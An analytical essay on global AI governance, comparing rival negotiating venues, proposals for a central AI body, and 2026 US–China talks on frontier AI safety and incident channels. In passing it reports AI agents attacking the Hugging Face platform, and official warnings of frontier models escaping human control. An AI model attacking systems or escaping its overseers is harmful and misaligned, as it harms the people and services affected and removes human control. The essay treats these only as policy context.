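Rival venues can also weaken rules that already exist, because a state may choose the least demanding venue. Election monitoring offers some evidence, since several organizations do it and foreign monitors need an invitation from the government whose election they will judge. In the 2009 symposium, Judith Kelley describes how Kenya's government refused two American organizations in 1992 and invited the Commonwealth Secretariat, from which it expected sympathy. Zimbabwe's government put up so many obstacles in 2000 and 2002 that only very friendly monitors remained.

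Kelley's data cover 577 election monitoring missions between 1980 and 2004. In 22 of them, monitors endorsed an election that another organization had denounced, and in another 34 they were ambiguous about a denounced election. These are about a tenth of the missions, and Kelley found that monitors usually agreed. A government could shop for a lenient tester of its companies' AI models much as it could for a lenient election monitor. But Kelley also thought that some governments would have admitted no monitors if the UN had been the only choice. A lenient AI test may likewise be better than no test, though it does harm if it replaces a strict one.

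Contradictory texts also make it harder to say what counts as a breach. Alter and Meunier expect lawyers to reconcile overlapping rules when governments want similar things. When governments disagree, they block efforts to clarify the rules, and each follows the reading it prefers. Alexander Betts, another contributor to the symposium, found this in refugee policy, where European governments got around refugee law without changing its wording. They created parallel talks on migration, where they arranged to keep potential refugees from reaching their territory and learned to describe people fleeing persecution as economic migrants.

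The same could happen with frontier models. One treaty might require tests before a company uses a model internally, and another only before the company sells it. A government that had joined both could let a company keep using an untested model internally and cite the second treaty. Its rival would call this a breach, and no court would have clear authority to decide.

Peters (2017) thinks lawyers should stop worrying about the fragmentation of international law, because courts, tribunals and other bodies have developed ways to coordinate its branches. That argument is reasonable for subjects that have courts, but AI has no tribunal of its own. The states most likely to disagree about a frontier AI treaty would have to consent before anyone could judge their disputes.

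Rival venues also reduce what a state would lose by leaving a treaty, and a state will accept a treaty's burdens only up to that loss. Suppose membership brings a state benefits worth 10. If it has no alternative, it will accept burdens of up to 10. If another venue offers benefits worth 6 and imposes no burdens, it will accept only up to 4, and negotiators who want to keep it must weaken the treaty. Benvenisti and Downs add that threatening to leave works mainly for powerful states, whose departure would hurt an institution most.

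Drezner's example is access to medicines. In 2001 developing countries persuaded the United States to accept the Doha Declaration, which made a public health exception to the WTO's patent rules. The United States then complicated the declaration's implementation at the WTO and wrote stricter patent protection into bilateral trade agreements. By 2006 the charity Oxfam had concluded that "little has changed". The weaker states' win in one venue did not prevent the United States from continuing the contest in others.

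There is some disagreement about how much a state loses by leaving. Christina Davis, also in the symposium, suggests that when states meet in many venues, breaking one agreement damages their reputation in all of them. Drezner answers that recent research had found that reputation matters less than scholars once believed.

The exit argument is more limited for frontier AI. The United States would mainly gain Chinese restraint from a safety agreement with China, and a club of American allies cannot supply that. Likewise, WAICO cannot supply China with American restraint. Smaller countries have more choice, because they can get training, investment and computing capacity from several sponsors. Rival venues are therefore more likely to draw smaller countries away from an agreement than to give either leading power a real substitute for it.

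### Too many meetings and too little time

Keeping up with several negotiations takes lawyers and technical specialists, and poorer governments have few of either. Drezner notes that some of them hire Western law firms, which leaves them short of money instead. In 2027 a foreign ministry that wants a say on AI will have to prepare for the UN Dialogue in New York, the summit in Geneva and the review of the Global Digital Compact, as well as WAICO if it has joined. Zambia complained about cost when it abstained in the UN vote of November 2026.

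Weaker states also lose a way of bargaining. In a legislature, small groups gain influence by trading votes across issues, which political scientists call logrolling. Benvenisti and Downs point out that this requires a venue that handles many issues together. A bloc of developing countries might support strict tests for frontier models in return for help with computing capacity. The bloc cannot easily offer that bargain if Shanghai handles the aid and the G7 handles the testing. This matters much more for a treaty meant to cover the world than for a deal between the United States and China.

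*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, described AI as developing faster than the rules meant to contain it. The hold-out game roughly illustrates how delay could build up. If the two states repeated the same gamble once a year, the chance that they were still apart would be 5/9 × 5/9, or about 31%, after two attempts and about 17% after three. Real governments would learn from each failure, so these figures are only illustrative.

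By September 2026, some of the pressure for action was coming from AI companies. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea but did not help work out the details. No venue had a mandate to turn that support into obligations for states.

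Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, the lack of an agreed venue would do the most harm then, because governments ready to act would first have to settle where to meet and who could attend.

### The case for one central body

The obvious remedy is a single organization. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an "International Artificial Intelligence Organisation" in 2018, and several later proposals would go further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans under which only one international laboratory could build the most powerful models. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP for a "Multinational AGI Consortium". Bilge would set the threshold for a joint laboratory at 10²³ FLOP and ban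 training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would define the laboratory's domain by level of risk instead of computing power.

These plans would end the rivalry between developers as well as the rivalry between venues. They would also require the United States and China to give up control of work that their leading companies already do. The consortium would take over models trained with only a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

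Cihon and two colleagues examined the general case for a central body in 2020. A year earlier, all three had joined in calling for specialized, central AI agencies in a submission to a UN panel, but their paper is more cautious. It draws six considerations from the history of other international regimes. Two favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design it.

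The first argument for a central body is its political power. The WTO has such authority over trade that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures because they fear conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this. A central body is also cheaper to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, have produced what lawyers call "treaty congestion". In AI, Cihon and colleagues worry that high costs will keep campaign groups away and leave companies with too much influence.

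One objection to a central body is that it is slow to create and can be brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Talks on a new technology tend to be especially hard when a few states hold most of it, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. A central body may also fail to adapt, as when the International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rulemaking in the 1990s. The other objection is that a central body faces a trade-off between depth and breadth.

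A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate without one. Many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually came together under the WTO, although this took decades, with much forum shopping and inaction.

Forum shopping can break a deadlock, but it can also let the stronger side get its way, as two of their cases show. When talks on landmines stalled in the UN forum on conventional weapons, campaigners and willing governments moved to a new process and produced a ban. Rich countries, by contrast, moved patent rules into the trade talks over the protests of developing countries, which had wanted the UN's trade and development body to handle them. Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States has led most successful moves, though weaker states and campaigners sometimes manage one too.

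AI governance already has a small example of talks moving between venues. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The move kept the idea alive, but neither China nor Russia belongs to the OECD.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might block better efforts while achieving little itself. They recommended watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps. The record on filling gaps is poor, since none of the main international venues had set a limit on computing power by December 2026.

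Relying on a single venue also makes it easier for one government to block an agreement. If 20 governments each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a text, all 20 would accept it only about 12% of the time. A second venue lets willing governments proceed without the objector, as they did on landmines. This works well only when the agreement can be effective without the objector. Other governments cannot restrain frontier AI development unless both the United States and China take part, whichever venue they use.

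Central rules don't necessarily require a central organization. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend one treaty with a common compute threshold, under which an international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. This would deal with contradictory rules and divide the work among several bodies, so that the capture or failure of one wouldn't compromise the whole system. Governments would still have to agree on where to negotiate the treaty.

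## The view that rival venues help agreement along

People who see a use for rival venues compare them with the central body that governments would actually agree to, which may be a poor one. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) argued that a loosely linked set of institutions, if it met certain standards, had advantages over any politically feasible comprehensive regime. In a lecture of the same name, Keohane (2010) conceded that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but called regime complexes "the best we can do under present political circumstances".

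A longer draft of the article, also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), describes what can go wrong when one institution has a monopoly. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. Governments found the scheme very hard to repair, and many were pressing for more credits rather than better ones. Keohane and Victor argued that competing schemes with stricter rules would have rewarded quality.

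Keohane and Victor set six standards for a regime complex. Its parts should support each other, answer to governments and the public, produce results, have clear rules, survive political shocks, and keep up with scientific knowledge. The climate institutions of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six. They also warned that a badly fragmented system could end in gridlock or a race to the bottom, so their case for rival venues is conditional.

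Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, apply the argument to AI. They want governments to put strengthening existing bodies ahead of creating new ones. Governments would do this by aligning the bodies' goals, sharing information between them and settling their conflicts. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. That is true of most AI, but less so of the largest models, which need advanced chips from a few suppliers.

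### Going round a deadlock

A body that includes every state often lets a few of them block the rest. For years the UN climate convention had no voting procedure, because adopting one required unanimity and oil exporters refused. Willing governments made some progress elsewhere. Keohane and Victor report that the World Bank was organizing a large fund against deforestation while UN talks on the subject stalled. In September 2009 the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, although it made little progress on emissions as a whole.

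A similar case in AI is the international panel that the United States blocked at the G7 in 2019. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* how it started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 members, including the United States. It grew to 29 members and in 2024 joined with the OECD, which brought the total to 44 governments. The new venue won over the government that had blocked the panel. But Roberts and colleagues found that the partnership had made little progress towards meaningful rules, and China never joined.

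For frontier AI, the willing states would have to include both the United States and China. Roberts and colleagues think an agreement between those two and the European Union might be enough to reduce the main risks.

### Trying several designs and dividing the work

When nobody knows which rules will work, several attempts are more likely to include a good one than a single attempt is to succeed. If each design has a 30% chance of working, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of three designs works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Kerry and colleagues call such attempts "natural experiments". The World Bank ran a small fund for emission-cutting projects in the late 1990s, and its experience helped negotiators write the rules for the Kyoto Protocol's emission credits. Those credits still turned out badly, so an early trial doesn't guarantee a good design.

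Kerry and colleagues' main AI example is a chain of texts that began in 2023. The G7 based its Hiroshima code of conduct on the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House a few months earlier. A group of supporting countries then brought in 49 governments from outside the G7. In 2024 the OECD finished a system for companies to report how they apply the code. Each body added something, and the first steps took only months.

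However, the governments copied the commitments before anyone knew whether they reduced risk. Experiments are useful only if someone can tell which ones worked. That is difficult with catastrophic risks, because a bad rule can look adequate for years before a disaster exposes it. Model tests are easier to compare, since two institutes can examine the same model and see whose methods find more of its dangerous abilities.

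Separate venues can also divide the work. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper lists four jobs for AI institutions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. Each job could involve a different group of countries. A scientific panel gains from including every country, while a security agreement may need only the few with the relevant capabilities.

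Keohane and Victor would have the universal body set reporting standards and host broad negotiations, but leave checking compliance and settling disputes to the states that have accepted demanding commitments. For AI, the UN panel could assess the risks and the OECD could collect company reports, while the United States and China arranged inspections between themselves. But the Carnegie Endowment expected broad agreement on collective security to be the hardest of the four jobs. A testing rule or a compute limit falls under that job, and the other three could make progress for years without any agreement on security.

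### Reform through outside options

A rival institution may be useful even if few states join it, because the risk of losing members can push an older one to change. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), argues that this depends on whether states have good alternatives in the policy area. Without such alternatives, unhappy members cannot credibly threaten to leave, and the institution can ignore them.

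Lipscy compares the World Bank with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Many kinds of donor can give development aid, so the Bank has competitors. A lender in a financial crisis needs a great deal of money at short notice, oversight of financial institutions around the world, and enough members to give it political cover for unpopular conditions. Few rivals to the IMF could offer all that. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes, more staff and more respect for its economic ideas at both institutions, and threatened to withhold money. It got its way much faster at the Bank. Differences in membership cannot explain the result, because the two institutions have identical members, as *Explaining Institutional Change*, an earlier article on the same theory, points out.

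Threats can also fail. In 1984 the United States demanded more influence at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, where every country has one vote. The other members refused, and the United States left. Serious reform came only in 1999, with a new director general. The United States did better at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, where it won new voting rules by threatening to withdraw funding, according to Stanford APARC's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. Lipscy also says in that interview that China created alternatives such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank because it was dissatisfied with existing aid institutions.

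The theory suggests that competition may improve some AI institutions more than others. Training courses and computing aid resemble development aid in that many sponsors can supply them, so WAICO could push the UN and Western governments to offer poorer countries more. A body that verified limits on frontier models would be more like the IMF, since it would need sensitive information and the participation of every leading developer. A rival could not easily replace it, so threats to leave would do less to improve it. Japan was also seeking influence over an existing institution. Giving dissatisfied members more influence over an AI body might make it more acceptable to them, but would not necessarily make its rules stricter.

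### Better offers to undecided states

Competition between the sponsors of rival venues may also benefit countries that have not chosen a side. In 2024, before the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, the United States announced a $100 million programme to widen access to AI. About $30 million was foreign aid, and AI companies were to supply the rest in money or credits. Kerry and colleagues note that in the same period China proposed its own action plan for building AI capacity. The timing is consistent with the two countries competing for support, but it doesn't show that either offer caused the other.

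Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes a more ambitious argument about "technological swing states", countries with enough technical ability to matter and enough freedom to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Even developers cannot fully explain how their most advanced models work, and neither great power can reliably verify the other's abilities or promises. Tran argues that this gives a trusted third country an opening to certify systems, audit how companies manage them, or translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. If this worked, it could help with the verification problem that makes a frontier AI agreement so difficult.

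Tran's evidence comes from three countries. South Korea delays choosing sides. In 2024 it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China while remaining an American ally. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore works with different powers on different subjects, and industry groups have used its AI governance framework as a template. India tries to change how others define the problem, and used its G20 presidency in 2023 to give more weight to development and inclusion.

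Of the three cases, the Korean waivers come closest to a better offer, but they were a trade concession to an ally, and Tran does not identify a Chinese bid that Washington had to match. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was also signalling that it might revoke them. Tran presents the study as an initial exploration, not a complete causal theory. It makes brokerage plausible, but the United States and China did not both accept a broker's audit of a frontier model in any of the three cases, so the part of brokerage that would matter most for a binding agreement remains untested.

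More generous offers could make strict rules harder to agree on. If two sponsors reward a country just for joining, that country has little reason to accept a third venue that demands inspections. The rewards would help a frontier AI agreement only if sponsors made them conditional on obligations.

### Signs of convergence

If rival venues help agreement along, their texts should become more alike, both camps should use the same technical standards, and some states should belong to both camps' bodies.

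The wording used in rival venues has converged to some extent. China's 2024 resolution at the UN borrowed a key phrase from the American one. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then endorsed principles drawn from them. As G20 members, China and Russia thus accepted language from an organization neither belongs to.

Regional forums show a similar pattern. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 documents from 2015 to 2024 from the G20, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). A language model helped with the first round of coding, and the researchers checked the quotations by hand. All four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy. Turobov and colleagues call the forums' approaches functionally equivalent,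 meaning that different methods can achieve similar results. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union wants data that represent African cultures.

The ten themes include neither testing frontier models nor limiting computing power. Turobov and colleagues also present the forums as a third path between the great powers, and cite the 62% of world output that APEC's members produce. But the United States and China are both in APEC and account for much of that output, so the figure is a poor measure of the economic weight of countries outside their rivalry.

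Governments can also endorse the same words while pursuing different policies. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. The European Union was moving to ban many uses of facial recognition, while China allowed systems that identify people's ethnicity. A frontier agreement could have the same problem if everyone endorsed "safety testing" without agreeing on what counts as a failed test.

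Technical standards are more specific. According to Kerry and colleagues, the main joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, has members from 59 countries and had published 21 AI standards by early 2025. Both Chinese and Western organizations take part. But these standards are voluntary unless a law requires them, and several bodies write them, so companies can choose the set they like best.

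Some states belong to venues in both camps, but the overlap is limited. Brazil signed WAICO's founding agreement and also belongs to the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI. It was also drafting a law that resembles the EU's AI Act. Serbia, another signatory, belongs to the partnership and the Council of Europe. Either country could carry proposals from one camp to the other. However, neither is a leading developer of frontier models, and both joined the older bodies before WAICO existed, so competition between venues did not create those ties. Among the leading developers, the overlap has sometimes shrunk. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the one from the Seoul summit the following year.

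### From soft texts to treaties

The main objection to this view is that these mechanisms could produce many declarations, principles and codes without legal force, but no binding agreement. AI diplomacy so far gives the objection considerable support. Ten years after the G7 took up AI in 2016, the United States and China had no treaty that required either to test its frontier models or limit computing power. Non-binding texts are also easy to neglect. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues reported that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to apply its proposed tools.

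Supporters reply that non-binding texts can prepare governments for treaties by letting them agree on definitions, try out reporting and learn whom they can trust before accepting legal duties. The Carnegie Endowment expects some AI commitments to become binding law eventually, and points to the Cold War, when hotlines and voluntary observation of military exercises complemented nuclear arms control. Institutions can also gain strength after they are founded. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They add that broad agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons helped, and that AI has no such consensus.

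The Council of Europe convention is a small example from AI itself. It takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding principles, so the negotiators did not have to write one from scratch. Its rule on testing is loose, however.

Examples like these cannot settle the matter, because they include only successes. Suppose that 40 of the last 50 treaties on new technologies each grew out of a different soft text. If states had adopted 400 soft texts over the same years, only 10% of those texts would have led to a treaty.

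A fair test would therefore follow every non-binding text on comparable subjects for the same number of years. It would count a success only when the states whose conduct mattered accepted a binding duty on the same problem. It would also need a comparison with similar subjects without such a text, since some of the treaties might have come anyway. Researchers could then check whether negotiators had used the earlier text, and whether governments had ever cited one as a reason to delay a treaty.

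For frontier AI, ten years may be too long to wait for the result. An earlier sign would be whether each new text specifies more exactly than the last which models need testing, who tests them and what happens when one fails. The G7 code and the OECD's reporting system moved a little in that direction, while the later AI summits moved away from it.

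## The view that the United States and China will decide, whatever the venue

Some people expect the United States and China to settle the question of binding rules between themselves, and to use a venue only to record what they have decided. Most leading developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese. On this view, a deal between the two countries is necessary because neither government is likely to restrain its own developers while the other's stay free. It would also be nearly sufficient, because it would cover most frontier development and the two governments could jointly press other countries to follow.

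The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports this view, because progress came when the United States and the Soviet Union changed their positions, without a change of venue. The two countries co-chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva that had met since 1962. It made little progress on the treaty while they disagreed about sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. After settling that dispute, they submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later.

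### Power, bargaining and enforcement

The best-known theory behind this view comes from Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Many scholars had asked how institutions help states reach the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that cannot be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Krasner argued that in global communications the harder question was which point on the frontier states would choose, and that power usually determined that choice.

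The hold-out game described earlier has this structure, since both states want to meet but each prefers a different venue. According to Krasner, a powerful state can get its preferred outcome by deciding who takes part, setting the rules (including who moves first), or linking the dispute to something else to change the payoffs. In the hold-out game, state B's best payoff in venue 2 is 3. Suppose state A threatens trade restrictions that would lower B's payoff by 2.5 if it goes there. B can then get at most 0.5 in venue 2 but at least 1 in venue 1, so it will go to venue 1 whatever it expects A to do.

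Krasner's cases also show when a venue has some influence. Countries with satellites could photograph other countries without anyone's cooperation, and the countries that objected won no binding rule against it. Radio signals, however, interfere with each other unless states coordinate, so developing countries could use their votes in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to weaken a first-come, first-served system that suited richer countries. Training a frontier model is more like satellite photography, since a government with enough chips can allow it at home without asking other states.

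Neither the United States nor China, however, is clearly powerful enough to prevail over the other. The United States can link AI talks to tariffs and advanced chips, while China can link them to rare earths, metals that many industries need. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

A long bargaining contest is therefore possible. Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* why states that would keep an agreement may still be slow to reach one. States first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for many years, cheating is less attractive because it risks that future cooperation. But better terms would also last for many years, so each state has more reason to hold out for them.

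A numerical example shows both effects. Suppose mutual restraint on AI is worth 3 a year to each state and an open race is worth 1. A state that cheats gets 5 for one year, after which the other finds out and the race resumes for good. Let δ be the value a state places on next year's payoff relative to this year's. The total values are then:

- keeping the agreement: 3/(1 − δ)
- cheating: 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

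Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when δ is 1/2 or more. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years instead of one, δ must be at least 0.71.

Suppose a state could refuse to sign for one year and then be sure of terms worth 3.5 a year instead of 3. By refusing, it loses 2 in the first year and gains 0.5δ/(1 − δ) afterwards. The state signs at once if δ is 0.6, because the gain is only 0.75, but holds out if δ is 0.9, because the gain is then 4.5. If both states reason this way, they may race for years even though each would have kept the agreement.

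A new venue would do little to change either power's reasons for holding out. A venue with inspectors could help with enforcement by detecting cheating sooner, but both powers would have to let the inspectors in. A government that expects a short race to give it a permanent lead would place little value on later years of cooperation, and no venue can easily change that expectation.

In a more radical version of the view, theories of regime complexes do not apply at all to strategic AI, by which its supporters mean systems that governments treat as a source of military or national power. States have kept strategic AI out of the overlapping institutions that these theories describe. For instance, they excluded military uses from the later UN resolutions and national security from the Council of Europe convention, so they have no rules on strategic AI to choose among. The argument is weaker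 for frontier models that companies sell to the public, because the EU AI Act already applies to American and Chinese companies that offer them in Europe.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

If the two powers will decide, their talks with each other should be the best guide to the prospects for an agreement. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but it was a political statement with no means of verification. The two governments do not appear to have held a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left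 office in January 2025.

AI returned to the agenda in 2026 through a series of leaders' meetings. Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) described the trip as probably the first of four meetings with Xi that year. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The two governments still had little trust in each other. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo by Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleging that Chinese entities were stealing American companies' frontier AI on an "industrial" scale.

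The more detailed talks took place on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng were discussing trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence at the end. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

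Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. According to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, and that he hoped to start work on protocols for AI agents that escape control and for dangerous users outside government. The article also quotes him as blaming OpenAI's management for an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools.

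Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also reports that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. The new restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

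It is unclear whether the AI dialogue formally met in November as planned. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, but neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the new trade council the day after it took place (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council*, 2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI is some evidence that no formal session took place, but officials may have held one privately or treated the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

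### What the two governments have published

The American and Chinese texts agree on the main points but differ in some details. The September wording below comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). For Shenzhen, the table compares Bessent's account with Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

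| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status in September | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
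| Human control, in Shenzhen | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi said the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. This discrepancy makes little practical difference, but it shows why one government's account of a shared understanding needs checking against the other's.

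The difference over Shenzhen matters more, because the Chinese account contains no commitment on military decisions and presents human control as Xi's proposal, not as something the two leaders agreed. In the same interview, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave many smaller operations uncovered. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear commitment, but the evidence for it is weaker, because both governments published the nuclear commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

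EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would require an alert, or what either government should do after receiving one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. None of the published statements creates a legal obligation.

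Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which began with more detail. The American and Soviet memorandum of June 1963 specified the equipment and the cable route between Washington and Moscow, but left each government free to decide when to use the line. A further agreement in 1971 obliged each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The AI channel could develop in the same way. A duty to report defined incidents would be one of the easier parts of a frontier AI agreement to write, but Washington and Moscow took eight years after setting up the hotline to agree on one.

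### Does Beijing want limits?

On this view, concern about catastrophe among officials in Washington or Beijing matters more than another UN resolution. Chinese statements on the subject became stronger in 2026. Xi said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

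*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

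The essay is good evidence that the party now allows, and probably wants, officials to discuss loss of control, but it doesn't show that China would accept inspectors or a cap on its own developers. Beijing also has other reasons to talk about safety. CSIS thought in May that China was trying to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Friendly talks on AI would serve those goals whatever China's leaders believe about the danger.

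American statements are also mixed. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

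These remarks suggest that the American government would rather lead alone than accept mutual caution. If so, evidence that China was complying with an agreement would not be enough to persuade the United States to hold back. The incident channel fits that preference, because even a state that wants to win a race benefits from knowing that an accident is not an attack. The progress of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the two governments will agree to limits than that they will cooperate on crisis communication.

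### What two countries cannot settle alone

A deal between two governments may not survive a change in either of them. The Geneva talks lapsed, and dialogue resumed in 2026 under different officials. A treaty would be sturdier but not permanent. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banning their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But it also reports that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.

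The choice of venue also affects talks between two countries. American diplomats and White House security staff met Chinese foreign ministry officials in Geneva, while the talks of September 2026 took place within a trade negotiation. Discussing AI in trade talks allows bargains that link safety to chips or tariffs. But a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt work on AI accidents, and the officials in charge may know more about trade than about model safety. The two leaders can move the subject to another venue whenever they like, but until they do, the trade officials' priorities will shape the agenda.

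Other countries control parts of the chip supply chain that a deal would depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. To keep advanced chip-making equipment from China, the United States had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports in 2023. A cap on computing power would be easier to enforce with these governments' help, so they could ask for something in return.

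Open-weight models are another gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Several Chinese companies release powerful models this way. Washington and Beijing could agree to stop future releases, but they could not recall the copies people already have, and a developer in a third country could build on them. The more further progress depends on very large amounts of computing power, the less this weakens a two-country deal.

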